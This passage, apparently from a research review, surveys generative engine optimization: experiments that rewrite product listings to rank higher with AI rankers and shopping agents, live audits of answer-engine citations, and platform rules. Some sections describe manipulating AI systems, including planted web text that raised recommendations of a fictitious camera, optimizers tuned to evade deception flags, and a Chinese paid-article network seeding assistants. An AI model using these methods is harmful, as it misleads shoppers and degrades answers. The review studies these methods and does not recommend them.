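Product listings suit this kind of test because an assistant's recommendations form an ordered list, and sellers benefit from a higher place. For *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) collected 13,746 detailed shopping requests from a Reddit forum about durable goods and matched each with ten Amazon listings. A language model rewrote one of the ten listings, and five other models ranked the products before and after the rewrite.

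The researchers first asked chatbots, in one sentence, to make a listing rank higher with AI, as a busy seller might. Rewrites by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved listings up a little over half a place on average, while rewrites by GPT-4o-mini moved them down about a third of a place.

Of fifteen more specific recipes, all carried out by GPT-4.1, only four matched or beat the one-sentence request. Advertising language lowered rankings by 1.2 to 2.3 places, depending on the ranking model. An authoritative tone, which GEO guides often recommend, lowered them by 1.4 places with GPT-5. These models seem to rank sales pitches lower, whereas the viewers in El and Zou's simulated audiences rewarded persuasion.

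Bagga and colleagues then had a language model revise each recipe repeatedly, using the ranking results as feedback. Of 75 combinations of recipe and ranking model, 63 improved, but much of this was recovery from bad starting points, and only 40 ended with a gain over the original listing. The best recipe gained about 0.3 places on average. GPT-5 and Claude each gained roughly twice that with a one-sentence instruction, so a seller would have done better to switch chatbots than to refine the instructions.

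The recipes started out very different but became similar as they were revised. Their instructions to the rewriter were to keep the facts, highlight concrete features, make them easy to compare and use the words a buyer would use. Amazon's guide for sellers gives similar advice.

Bagga and colleagues also tested whether deception improved rankings. They instructed the ranking models to mark down listings that looked misleading, then tried deliberately manipulative rewrites. Rewrites that a model flagged more often tended to lose more places. An optimizer instructed to raise rankings without being flagged produced restrained, factual prose. One set of rewriting instructions that demanded extreme superlatives initially lowered rankings by 4.1 places with GPT-5, but raised them by 0.5 places after the optimizer toned it down.

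This is encouraging, but it covers only deception that a reader can detect from the text. A ranking model can detect that "the best kettle ever made" is an exaggeration, but not that a kettle listed as boiling in three minutes takes four. In a small check, volunteers scored 100 rewrites at 91 out of 100 for faithfulness to the original listing, which suggests that this rewriter seldom invented facts. A seller could still instruct it to invent them. Experiments in Martinez's survey have shown that text planted in a web page can also make AI systems recommend a product more often.

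Unlike an assistant, a shopping agent buys the product itself. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure how each affected what agents bought. The agents favoured certain positions on the page, but these differed between models. They tended to avoid products labelled as sponsored and to choose those that the shop endorsed. When an AI made small changes to a product's description to appeal to AI buyers, the seller could win a substantially larger share of purchases.

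If agents keep avoiding sponsored products, advertising will do less for sellers and their listings will matter more. Since models differ in what they favor, sellers would have to write for whichever agent their customers use, or settle for a description that does fairly well with all of them.

### When competitors optimize too

Most of these experiments let one page or seller optimize while its competitors stay unchanged. Puerto and colleagues varied how many of ten competing products adopted the same method, from one to all ten. The average gain per adopter fell steadily toward zero as more products adopted it.

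When ten products are ranked from 1 to 10, their places always add up to 55, so one product can rise only if others fall. If a single adopter gains 0.36 places, the other nine lose 0.04 each on average. If all ten adopt, their average gain is zero and each has paid for the rewriting. Every seller still has a reason to do it, because a seller who stops while the others continue will slip down the list. Shares of an AI answer also have a fixed total, which is why the gains of lower pages in Aggarwal and colleagues' test came with losses for the top pages.

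Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared optimization methods directly in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* For each of 80 invented brands, they published six versions of one product page, the original and five rewrites by different methods. They then gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok the addresses of the six pages and asked for a ranking. The pages were live, but the engines did not have to find them.

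CORE, an optimizer that revises its text in response to rankings, took first place for 66% to 76% of the brands on the three engines. Its training included feedback from ChatGPT's own rankings, which gave it an advantage. When Claude read the same texts, it ranked CORE's version last on average, at 5.56 out of 6, and most often preferred the original. Even the three engines that favoured CORE agreed on the winning version for only 49% to 66% of the brands, so a seller could not assume that a text that won on one engine would win on another.

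The results also varied with how the researchers presented the pages. On ChatGPT, CORE won 73.8% of the time when its page came last in the list and 93.8% when it came first. On Gemini, it won 82.5% of the time when the order varied at random between brands, but only 23.8% when it always came last and 28.8% when it always came first. Order alone can hardly explain this, so something else probably differed between the runs, and no single Gemini percentage is very reliable.

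Some of the competition was also dishonest. The rewriting covered each product's seven customer reviews as well as its description, and a real seller who did that would be faking reviews. The researchers checked only the numbers in the descriptions. All 80 descriptions written by the method that adds statistics contained figures that the product's specifications didn't support, such as an "18% improvement in heat retention". That method came second in Aggarwal and colleagues' original test.

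Even when sellers' optimizations cancel out in the rankings, they can change what shoppers read. Shoppers could compare products more easily if every seller added the price and full specifications, but they would be worse informed if every seller added invented statistics. Bagga and colleagues leave open which would happen. An experiment could find out by letting optimizers rewrite none, a quarter, half and then all of the listings for the same products. At each step, the researchers would check the assistant's recommendations against what the products can actually do.

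## Optimization for AI answers on the live web

Outsiders can send a commercial answer engine questions and record which pages it cites, and website owners can count the visitors it sends them. This evidence comes from engines that people use, but outsiders can't change one page inside an engine while holding everything else constant. As with audits of search results, there is also no unoptimized web to compare with.

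### Different engines, different pages

In December 2025, Grossman, Smith and colleagues ran 11,500 queries through Google and Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's chatbot models, for *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026). They compared three lists of sources for each query: Google's first page of ordinary results, the AI Overview above it, and Gemini's answer. The table gives the average overlap between two lists, meaning the pages in both as a share of the pages in either. For the last three rows, the researchers ran 100 of the queries twice at the same time.

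| Lists compared | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Google results and AI Overview | 18% |
| Google results and Gemini | 16% |
| AI Overview and Gemini | 11% |
| Google results, same query twice | 78% |
| AI Overview, same query twice | 66% |
| Gemini, same query twice | 46% |

Each list had about nine sources, so an 18% overlap means that two lists share about three pages. Chance can't explain differences this large, because lists from the same system overlap far more than lists from different systems.

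Ordinary search engines can also have low overlap with each other, though. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, Google's ordinary results overlapped less with Bing's (0.14) than with Google's own AI Overviews (0.23). Site owners could mostly ignore the difference between Google and Bing because few people used Bing.

AI Overviews also draw on pages far down Google's rankings. Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues (2025) found in *Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* that 53% of the websites AI Overviews used were missing from the top ten ordinary results, and 27% from the top 100. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), which followed 55,393 trending queries over 40 days, puts the share missing from the first page at nearly 30%. The studies used different queries, so their figures need not agree.

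The websites that gain from AI answers tend to be less popular. For Grossman and colleagues' queries, Google's first ordinary result came from one of the 1,000 most popular websites 52.7% of the time, compared with 40.0% for the first source in an AI Overview and 32.6% for Gemini's first source. Some big publishers have adapted by keeping their pages out of Gemini's answers. Gemini never cited 21 popular ones, including *The New York Times*, the BBC and Reuters, all of which block the crawler setting that lets Google use their pages there.

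### Sources that change within the hour

Schulte and colleagues asked four engines 32 Swiss consumer questions every day for about six weeks. The cited sources overlapped by 34% to 42% from one day to the next, depending on the subject. When they asked the same questions up to ten times within a day, the overlap was 32% to 43%. A site that drops out of an answer from one day to the next therefore probably did so by chance, and the engine may not have changed.

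Studies disagree on which engine is steadiest. In Schulte and colleagues' same-day runs, Gemini repeated the most sources (51%), and Perplexity repeated 28%. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) found about 30% for Gemini and 50% for Perplexity.

The engines do change over longer periods. Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months and found that the two sets of AI Overviews shared only 18% of their pages, compared with 45% for ordinary results. The answers covered much the same subjects both times, so a publisher's page can disappear from an answer that still makes the page's points. Yes-or-no answers were less reliable. When asked whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, Google's AI Overview answered no, then yes five minutes later.

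Random variation in AI answers averages out with enough repeated questions. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, collected 158,099 answers to commercial questions over 90 days, most of them about home internet in the United States. A page's citations on odd days correlated at 0.82 with its citations on even days. But the pages that did well within a site kept changing. For ChatGPT, two-week periods shared 40% of this variation when they were two weeks apart, but only 14% when they were ten weeks apart. A publisher can measure where it stands now, but the engine will have changed by the time a three-month plan is complete.

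### AI-written and optimized pages among the sources

In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. They could extract the text of 19,154 of the cited pages, and a detector classified about 16% of these as AI-written. The share was 28% for Copilot and 7% for ChatGPT.

The detector probably misses many AI-written pages. It missed 31% of 105 articles from sites that journalists had identified as AI-written. If it misses the same proportion of cited pages, the true share of cited pages that are AI-written is about 23% (16% / 0.69). That is close to Visokay and colleagues' estimate that 24% of all web pages contain text that AI wrote or edited, so the audit doesn't show that engines prefer such pages. *User First Intelligence* mentions a study that suggests they do. In that study,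 AI Overviews on subjects such as health and money cited AI-written documents more often than human-written ones, even after accounting for how high each had ranked.

A page can be written by AI without being optimized for AI answers. Chu, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *GEO-Flag*, trained a detector on pages before and after GEO rewriting. They ran it on 10,095 pages that Google Search and Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries, and it flagged 8.9%. Among pages that state when they were last modified, it flagged 7.0% of those from 2024, 12.8% of those from 2025 and 16.4% of those from 2026.

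Some of that rise may come from false alarms. In tests, the detector's false-alarm rates for ordinary AI-written and human-written pages differed by almost 11 percentage points. If the rate is higher for AI-written pages, and they make up a quarter of all pages, the difference would add nearly 3 points to the share flagged, and that share would grow as AI writing spread. The detector flagged 8.1% of Google Search's pages and 9.1% of Gemini's, so optimized pages seem to have little special advantage with Gemini.

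### What cited pages have in common

GEO guides tell site owners to add question-and-answer blocks, summary boxes, author notes and labels that software can read. Pages with these features get more citations, but Chen and Koudas found that the advantage disappears when each page is compared only with others on the same website.

| Feature | Extra citations, comparing all websites | Extra citations, within one website |
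|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer block | 18.1% | −3.4% |
| Summary box | 20.9% | 6.9% |
| Named author | 14.9% | −4.6% |
| Machine-readable labels | 7.5% | −5.3% |
| Faster page | 11.7% | −1.1% |

None of the figures in the last column is statistically distinguishable from zero. Popular websites use these features more, and engines cite popular websites more for other reasons. Suppose every page of a big site gets 100 citations and every page of a small one gets 10, with or without these features. The big site puts question-and-answer blocks on 43 of its 100 pages and the small one on 23 of its 100, the proportions Chen and Koudas found on the most and least cited quarters of websites. Pages with the blocks then average 69 citations and pages without them 48, even though the blocks have no effect on citations.

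Pages whose best paragraph more closely matched the questions people ask had more citations than others on the same site, by 15.5% for each standard deviation in the match. A closer title match went with 14.1% more. But everything the researchers measured about a page explained only 2.8% of the differences in ChatGPT's citations within a site, while the results of ChatGPT's own searches explained 32%. These are associations, and they come from small, cheap models that the companies sell to developers, so the consumer products may behave differently.

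### Visits from ChatGPT to one website

GEO success stories usually quote a growth figure. In *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth*, Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026) use logs from Glasp, their company's website for highlighting and sharing web pages, to show how misleading such figures can be.

In January 2026 Glasp began optimizing hundreds of thousands of pages of questions and answers about YouTube videos. Staff merged duplicate URLs, added pages that AI crawlers had requested but not found, turned titles into questions, and rewrote the opening summaries as complete short answers. They did not change the rest of the site.

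From January to May, visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold across the site. They grew 6.1-fold on the optimized pages and 3.5-fold on the untouched ones, which benefited only from ChatGPT's own growth. The optimization might explain the ratio between the two, 1.75. A second estimate, based on weekly data and adjusted for the YouTube pages already gaining ground, is a 1.82-fold jump in January, with a 95% range of 1.31 to 2.54.

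Watanabe and Nakayashiki then ran a placebo test. They estimated the jump as if the work had begun on various earlier dates in the second half of 2025, when nothing had changed. If false dates often produce jumps as large as the real one, the real one is weak evidence. The p-value was 0.16, meaning that about one false date in six produced a jump that large, and the largest false jump slightly exceeded the real one.

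In July 2025, ChatGPT sent 0.95 visits to the YouTube pages for every visit it sent to the rest of the site. By October, before anyone had optimized the pages, that ratio had more than doubled to 2.02, so the later 1.8-fold increase could easily be a continuation of that growth. The test could also miss a real effect, because half a year of weekly data contains few false dates to try.

The size of the gain also depends on the starting month. The ratio was 1.91 in December, 4.67 in January and 8.16 in May, so it grew by a factor of 1.75 from January but 4.3 from December. Some of any gain also came from the added pages, and that part doesn't show whether the rewriting worked. Glasp could have resolved most of these uncertainties by rewriting a random half of the eligible pages, and the researchers list such a trial as future work.

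Better evidence on traffic is scarce. Martinez's survey of 45 studies includes a company's report of a 20% rise in traffic against a comparison group, but the report doesn't adequately explain how the company formed the groups.

### What the GEO trade sells

The simplest product is measurement. Ranqo, the company behind Kumar (2026), *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale*, sends sets of questions to five AI engines and reports how often each client's brand appears, where it ranks and the tone used to describe it. Ranqo also audits the client's pages and drafts articles for questions where the client never appears, then uses an AI tool to make the drafts sound more natural. Kumar leaves testing whether the articles earn more citations to future trials.

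Ranqo's records of more than 100 brands show why small firms buy GEO services. When tracking began, household names such as Nike appeared in 73% of relevant AI answers, mid-sized brands in 44% and small ones in 11%. A growing small brand would presumably appear more often even without GEO, so a seller could take credit for an increase it didn't cause.

Other firms sell publication on sites that the engines read. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) surveyed such sellers between January 2025 and March 2026, then bought one service and traced it from payment to the published post to citations in AI answers. One successful purchase shows that the service can work, but not how often.

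### A paid network in China

In March 2026, China's national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major AI assistants, within days, to recommend a fictitious product as the best of its kind. In *GEOHunter*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger operation. They ordered two articles about an invented company from a GEO seller, noted which accounts published them, and searched for the other clients those accounts wrote about. This led them to 1,985 accounts on three Chinese platforms and an estimated 466,357 paid articles.

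Nearly all the articles for lesser-known clients promoted ordinary things such as skincare, health products and courses. On Bilibili, a video platform that also hosts articles, the typical account had nine followers, so the articles must have been meant for search engines and assistants. The favoured format was a ranked list of products with the client's at the top. On the main group of Bilibili accounts, such lists and similar buying advice grew from 16% of paid articles in 2024 to 57% in 2025.

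New accounts brought most of that growth. Accounts that started in 2025 published half of that year's articles, and 79% of theirs were in the new format. Among accounts active in both years, the typical share of articles in that format rose only from 7% to 10%. The laboratory contests couldn't capture this turnover because their writers all stayed to the end.

Tang and colleagues then put buyers' questions to nine assistants. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. The share rises to 20% if every cited page that named the client is counted, but that includes genuine coverage. Wenxin, the assistant of the Chinese search company Baidu, cited about 60 of the roughly 70 cited pages that the network had written, and ChatGPT cited none. Wenxin often cites Baidu's own publishing platform, Baijiahao.

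In a separate set of questions, the network's clients appeared in 52% of answers and the leading brand in the category appeared in 68%. Nobody recorded how often the assistants named these clients before they started paying, so it is unclear how much of the 52% is due to the network. Clients that bought more articles were no more likely to appear. The client appeared in 59% of answers that cited a page mentioning it and in 15% of other answers, which could mean that the articles work or that better-known clients get both more coverage and more mentions.

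The sellers reacted to publicity. The March broadcast had used ranked lists as its example, and the share of the Bilibili group's paid articles with titles announcing a ranking fell from 50% in December 2025 to 18% the following September. One bicycle brand's campaign kept publishing rankings until the end of August, then switched to other forms within days. Of its 80 articles in early September, 71 took other forms, and many of those called rankings or AI answers misleading and then gave the brand's "real" standing. Most of the accounts posting the new titles had posted rankings for the brand in August, so in this case existing producers did revise their work. The switch coincided with an official bulletin against GEO marketing, though Tang and colleagues can't rule out that the client wanted something new.

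### Russian sites and thin coverage

Political publishers may be doing the same thing on a larger scale. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on building a language model for European languages, explains why the model's developers filtered out the Pravda network, a group of more than 190 pro-Russian websites that a French government agency exposed in 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to get into language models' training data than to attract readers. An audit of ten leading chatbots found that they repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their responses.

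The rival explanation is a data void, a subject on which reputable sources have published little. An engine that searches for an obscure rumour may find only the sites that spread it, whether or not anyone set out to influence chatbots. Allaham and Diakopoulos describe the same concern, that AI-written pages may fill the gaps authoritative sources leave.

The audit's figure of a third doesn't show whether flooding or a data void is responsible. If its questions came from the network's own stories, they would lean toward claims that few other outlets had addressed. Asking about well-covered subjects would be a better test, because flooding should distort those answers too, while a data void should not. Both explanations may be partly right, since flooding works best where there is little competing coverage. Blocking the network's sites helps in either case, but a data void also needs new reporting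 to fill it.

Tests with invented products have a related weakness, because no real reviews exist to contradict the planted text. In an experiment that Martinez describes, planted text raised the share of answers recommending a fictitious camera from 34% to 59%.

### SEO renamed, an arms race, or mostly ineffective

The live evidence supports Google's claim that GEO is ordinary SEO, at least as a description of the work, because engines cite pages that they can find and that match what people ask. But a high ranking on Google doesn't necessarily carry over to AI answers. In Chen and Koudas's data, the pages that ChatGPT and even Google's own Gemini retrieved were almost never those that Google or Bing returned for the same searches. Links, a traditional focus of SEO, were more strongly associated with citations from Gemini than from ChatGPT. For each standard step up in the number of sites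 linking to them, pages had 34% more citations from Gemini but only 4% more from ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas counted the links after the citations, so the citations may have led to some of the links.

Grossman and colleagues doubt that GEO works reliably, because engines cite very different pages and each engine's sources vary widely between runs. The first reason is good, since publishers would have to optimize for each engine separately. The second is weaker, because a rewrite that improves a page's chances of being cited still gets it more citations over thousands of answers. The variation makes this gain hard to detect, which also makes it easy to sell services that don't work.

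The sceptics' case is stronger for the features that GEO guides recommend, which had no detectable effect within a website. That finding concerns changes to a client's own pages. The Chinese network instead adds pages for the engines to retrieve, and it got into the answers of at least some assistants. "Mostly ineffective" therefore seems a fair description of much of the advice that GEO firms publish, but it may be wrong about paid placement.

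Outsiders have mostly seen the optimizers' side of this arms race. The Chinese accounts changed their titles after the broadcast, but the number of accounts publishing each month did not fall. Tang and colleagues argue that filtering articles by their text will not be enough, because each paid article looks ordinary by itself. They recommend looking for accounts that post for the same clients at the same time, much as researchers caught Amazon sellers through the reviewers they shared. Baidu could do this more easily than any outsider because it runs both Wenxin and the platform where most of the cited accounts publish, although those accounts also supply the platform with articles.

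## Platform rules and advice to producers as a way to steer them

Platforms can also influence what producers make by publishing advice and rules. In May, Google (2026) announced a guide for site owners who want to appear in its AI answers. On the same day, it said its spam policies cover those answers too, according to PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode*. Platforms also steer producers with dashboards and conditions for payment. It is hard to tell how much any of this changes what people publish, because platforms seldom give advice without backing it with a ranking change or money.

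### What Google and Microsoft tell site owners

Much of Google's guide covers work that site owners can skip. Google says they don't need to cut articles into small pieces, write in a special style for AI, or add llms.txt files, which summarize a site for language models. It also says planting "inauthentic mentions" of a brand on other sites helps less than people think.

Above all, Google recommends "non-commodity" content, which offers something readers can't get anywhere else. Its example of commodity content is an article called "7 Tips for First-Time Homebuyers". It prefers a first-person account by buyers who waived the inspection and saved money. Google's AI can already produce ordinary tips, so Google needs pages that add to them. The advice suits Google and searchers who have just read an AI answer, but a first-time buyer might be better off with the seven tips, because they probably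 include getting an inspection.

Microsoft is much friendlier to GEO. Search Engine Journal reports that in February 2026 Microsoft rewrote its Bing guidelines to cover its AI assistant, Copilot, and named GEO as a practice with its own recommendations. Microsoft advises site owners to state facts directly, use names consistently, put the essentials near the top of the page and keep each page to one topic. Sites that break the guidelines can lose visibility or disappear from Bing, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)*.

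Both companies may be right about their own systems. Google says it can find the relevant part of a page that covers several topics. A model that receives only a short extract of a page, as ChatGPT's often does, will miss anything further down. The kettle reviewer can move the noise measurements to the top without losing anything on Google.

Following Microsoft's advice on single topics is riskier. The reviewer could split one test of twelve kettles into twelve pages, then add a page for every question a shopper might ask about each kettle. Google warns that making separate pages for every variation of a search, mainly to manipulate rankings or AI answers, breaks its policy on scaled content. A site owner who follows Microsoft's advice could therefore break Google's spam rules, depending on how far they take it and why.

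Microsoft's guidelines have a similar problem. They now treat text engineered to trigger citations as a form of keyword stuffing, although the recommendations above are also ways to get cited.

### Who gains from the advice

The argument for publishing advice is that producers waste a lot of effort on wrong theories about ranking. Suppose a site owner has 40 hours a month and spends 15 of them on llms.txt files, chopped-up articles and planted mentions. If Google is right that these don't help and the owner believes it, that frees 15 hours. The owner will spend them on better articles only if those bring in more visitors or money, which advice alone can't ensure.

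One objection is that producers turn advice into a checklist. On its help page about "people-first" content, Google asks site owners whether they change the dates on pages without substantially changing the content, and whether they write to a word count because they heard that Google prefers one, so people were evidently doing both. First-hand experience is just as easy to imitate, since a language model can write a convincing story about a sewer line in seconds.

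A case in Wilson-Beales's newsletter shows that completing a checklist may prove little. Joeri Vanhamel, a consultant, worked for a medical device company whose doctor-written articles AI models never cited. He filled in the doctors' biographies and connected their scattered author profiles. A month later, one tool's visibility score for Gemini had risen from 27 to 83 out of 100 when Gemini answered without searching, but had barely moved when it searched. Vanhamel says this is only a correlation. The pattern is also odd, because edits to a site should affect answers that use search before they affect what the model learned in training.

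Another objection is that the platform decides which kinds of effort are honest. Caitlin Petre, Brooke Erin Duffy and Emily Hund (2019) call this "platform paternalism" in *"Gaming the System"*. They argue that platforms present the line between legitimate strategy and gaming as a moral one, although it is blurry and largely follows the companies' material interests.

Some of the current advice fits that description. Microsoft lets publishers limit Copilot to a page's address, title and snippet with the NOCACHE tag, but recommends against it for publishers who want richer citations. More text may well lead to better citations, but it also gives Microsoft more material for answers that replace visits. Google's conduct elsewhere also gives reason for suspicion. In July, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google Search ranked the company's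 own shopping, flight and hotel services more favourably than it should. But a platform can profit from good advice, and Google needs searchers to be satisfied with what they find.

General advice is also hard to act on. When Google introduced new spam policies in March 2024, it said creators who had been making satisfying content didn't need to do anything special. A site owner whose traffic then fell could conclude that their content had not been satisfying, but could not tell from the advice what to change.

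### Dashboards and payment rules

Dashboards steer producers by making one number easy to track. Microsoft's *Introducing AI Performance in Bing Webmaster Tools Public Preview* describes a report that shows how often AI answers cite a site and which of its pages they cite. Microsoft tells advertisers in *The AI Performance dashboard* that seeing the searches behind those citations turns the report into "an optimization tool".

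Microsoft also recommends tracking appearances and eligibility for citation instead of relying on clicks alone, since a fall in clicks doesn't always mean a fall in visibility. But visibility without visits is less useful to publishers that depend on advertising. If a magazine's citations rise from 1,000 to 3,000 a month while its visits fall from 5,000 to 3,000, its visibility has tripled, but its advertising income has probably fallen by about 40%. A kettle maker might welcome the same figures, because it earns its money from selling kettles.

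The next step is software that recommends changes to producers' content. Microsoft promises in *Building a new AI economy that creates value for everyone* that Clarity, its analytics product, will do this using citation data. Each site's gain would probably shrink as its competitors followed the same recommendations, as with the rewriting methods researchers have tested.

Microsoft tells advertisers that its search technology supports "nearly every major AI assistant". The dashboard may not represent all of them, though, since RESONEO found that ChatGPT's fast mode relied mostly on OpenAI's own index.

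Payment rules influence producers more than a dashboard does, at least for producers who depend on the platform's money. YouTube shares advertising revenue with channels that pass its review and have at least 1,000 subscribers and either 4,000 hours of public viewing in the past year or 10 million views of short videos in 90 days. In July 2025 YouTube renamed its "repetitious content" rule "inauthentic content" and specified that it covers mass-produced videos. The company called this a clarification because such videos were already ineligible for payment. It still lets creators use AI.

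Losing a share of advertising money should discourage people who fill YouTube channels with near-identical videos to collect it. It gives people who earn money elsewhere no reason to stop, such as the owners of the Facebook pages that used AI images to send visitors to other websites. It also doesn't by itself remove a video from recommendations. YouTube changed the wording of its rule for every channel at once, so there is no comparison group to show whether the change led creators to make fewer mass-produced videos.

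### Whether advice works by itself

There is little direct evidence that advice alone changes what producers make. Facebook's 2014 post about clickbait, for example, came with a ranking change, so any response by producers could have been to the post or to the new ranking.

Kerkhof's study of YouTube's ten-minute threshold comes closest to separating the effect of information from the effect of reward, because creators lengthened their videos when they learned of a payment rule that had not changed. But the study can't show that producers will follow advice that earns them nothing.

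The student ranking contests suggest that producers follow the ranking when it conflicts with advice, since students copied a text planted at the top, contrary to what their course had taught them. The rise in Google penalties that consultants reported this autumn is weaker evidence of the same thing. According to Wilson-Beales, most of these penalties were for thin content, spam or mass-produced pages, and Google had published its rule on mass-produced pages more than two years earlier. Publishing the rule may have deterred many other businesses, but nobody has measured this.

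Amazon recommends product titles of at most 60 or 80 characters but allows up to 200, so its listings would allow a simple test of whether sellers follow advice. Title lengths should bunch just below the recommended maximum if they do, and just below 200 if they respond only to enforced limits.

Google and Microsoft could run a better experiment, because both can already contact registered site owners. General advice sent to a random half of them would not work well, since trade websites would pass it on to the other half within hours. But a message about a particular site is hard to pass on. Google could find owners who change the dates on articles without updating them, tell a random half which of their pages it has noticed, leave the ranking alone, and see how many owners in each half stop.

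### Renting out a good reputation

A newspaper can earn money by letting a specialist company run a coupon section on its site that benefits from the newspaper's standing in search. Google's March 2024 policy against renting out a site's reputation can apply to such sections, and producers have contested the policy before a regulator.

At first, Google allowed outside content if the host was closely involved in it. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Web Search Spam Policies* quotes the definition of close involvement, which required the host's own staff, or freelancers working for them, to produce unique content. In November 2024, Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* tightened the rule so that the host's involvement no longer excused a page. Publishers could comply by moving the content to a new domain without an established reputation, but moving it to another respected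 site could move the violation there too.

The European Publishers Council complained that the rule fell hardest on news publishers, who routinely earn money from advertising and affiliate partnerships, according to The Next Web (2026). The European Commission opened an inquiry on 13 November 2025. EUbusiness reports that the Commission was concerned that the rule seemed to hit a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to make money. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the EU's Investigation into Google's Search Policy* explains that the inquiry rests on the Digital Markets Act, which requires Google to give businesses access to its search engine, and to rank them, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments*.

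The Star's *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google had offered changes and interested parties had a chance to comment. Google announced the resulting changes on 28 August in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026). Since 30 August, manual penalties under this rule have not affected results shown to people in the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein. In that area, Google may instead separate the outside section from the rest of the site, so that it ranks on its own merits. Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, points out that the same page can therefore rank in Berlin but disappear from results in Boston. The change was meant to settle the inquiry, according to a Reuters report cited in The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU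 publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*. The Commission does not appear to have announced a decision closing the case by early December.

The two treatments create different incentives. Suppose a company's coupon pages would earn $10 a day on a new domain of their own and $50 a day on a newspaper's site:

| | Until Google acts | After Google acts, searchers outside Europe | After Google acts, searchers in the EEA |
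|---|---|---|---|
| On the newspaper's site | $50 | $0 | $10 |
| On a new domain | $10 | $10 | $10 |

Outside the EEA, renting space pays only if Google takes long enough to notice, which in this example means more than a fifth of the company's planning period. In the EEA, renting is never worse than starting a new domain, so the company loses nothing by trying it. The table assumes that a penalty removes all the income and that Google separates the pages, though Google says only that it may do so.

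ITIF's *Google's Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026) describes the change as a cost of European regulation. Google says it remains concerned that broad application of the law could stop it from dealing with real threats to its results. Both have a point about deterrence, especially since Google describes its human reviews as rare. But separate ranking removes the advantage that the rule targets, and a penalty can hide a useful coupon page from searchers. It is not yet clear whether European results have got worse, though outsiders could study this by comparing how many hosted pages appear for the same searches in Berlin and Boston before and after 30 August.

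Google also published new criteria for judging hosted content everywhere. Reviewers consider whether the section looks like the rest of the site, whether its quality is similar, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single factor is decisive. In Google's examples, it would probably leave alone a coupon section that a publisher runs with a partner, if the section is easy to reach from the homepage, names the publisher as responsible, and has a link for reporting codes that don't work. It would probably act against an unsigned article about CBD oil on a business site that was copied from a marketplace and is missing from the site's menus.

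After two years of argument, the host's oversight counts again. The examples are more useful than a general call for quality, but they also give a checklist to any publisher who wants to keep renting out space. Matching the fonts, adding a menu link and putting an editor's name on the page are easy. Some items, such as having someone answer complaints about broken codes, would help readers even if the publisher only wanted to comply. Others, like matching the fonts, could make an outside advertisement harder to recognize.

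### Anthropic's rule on seeding sources

Companies that supply AI writing tools can also set rules for producers. In October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a new section on deceptive activity, which took effect on 12 November. The company said that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used its Claude models to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. It had already prohibited this, but in rules scattered across several sections of the policy.

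One clause of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids using Claude to plant content that "misrepresents its origin, authorship, or independence" in the sources that search engines and AI answers draw on. Its example is a network of sites that pose as unaffiliated sources and back up the same claims. The section also bans fake reviews and selling any of these practices as a service. According to Wilson-Beales, Mike King, the SEO consultant who helped publicize the Google leak, picked out the clause on planted content as the part that matters for search.

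The clause concerns who is speaking, so it is narrower than a ban on GEO, or even on dishonest GEO. Other sections of the policy cover some kinds of false content, such as misleading medical information. The table compares the clause with Google's spam policies.

| Use of Claude | Anthropic's clause on seeding sources | Google's spam policies |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a company's own signed page to put the facts first | Doesn't apply | Allowed, though Google thinks it unnecessary |
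| Adding an invented statistic to that page | Doesn't apply, because the author is no secret | No specific rule, though Google defines spam partly as deceiving users |
| Publishing a page for every likely search | Doesn't apply | Forbidden if the main purpose is manipulation |
| Running ten blogs that pose as independent reviewers | Forbidden | Can count as scaled content abuse |

The paid network of Chinese accounts that Tang and colleagues traced would fall under the last row if its writers used Claude and hid the common source. The laboratory optimizers that added unsupported figures to product pages would mostly fall under the second row.

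In the same revision, Anthropic relaxed a rule that affected far more publishers. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that automatically generated content for outside publication is no longer on the company's list of high-risk uses, which meant that a person had to review it and the publisher had to disclose the use of AI. Under the revised policy, a firm may no longer pretend that ten of its sites are independent of each other, but it can fill one openly owned site with AI articles without disclosing the use of AI. This distinction is defensible because hidden ownership makes one opinion look like ten, though it leaves search engines to deal with mass-produced pages.

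The rule will probably be hard to enforce, because what breaks it usually happens outside the conversation with Claude. A request for a favourable kettle review looks the same whether it comes from a freelancer with one client or a firm that owns ten review sites. Anthropic may notice if one account asks for fifty such reviews under different names. But a seller can spread the work over several accounts or use a model that anyone can download, since a kettle review doesn't require the most capable one.

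Anthropic now reserves the right to act when it suspects a violation, rather than when it learns of one, and its possible responses now include warnings and limits. The lower threshold makes sense when the proof is on someone else's website. It also raises the risk of mistakes, for example with a marketing agency that writes honestly for many clients from one account.

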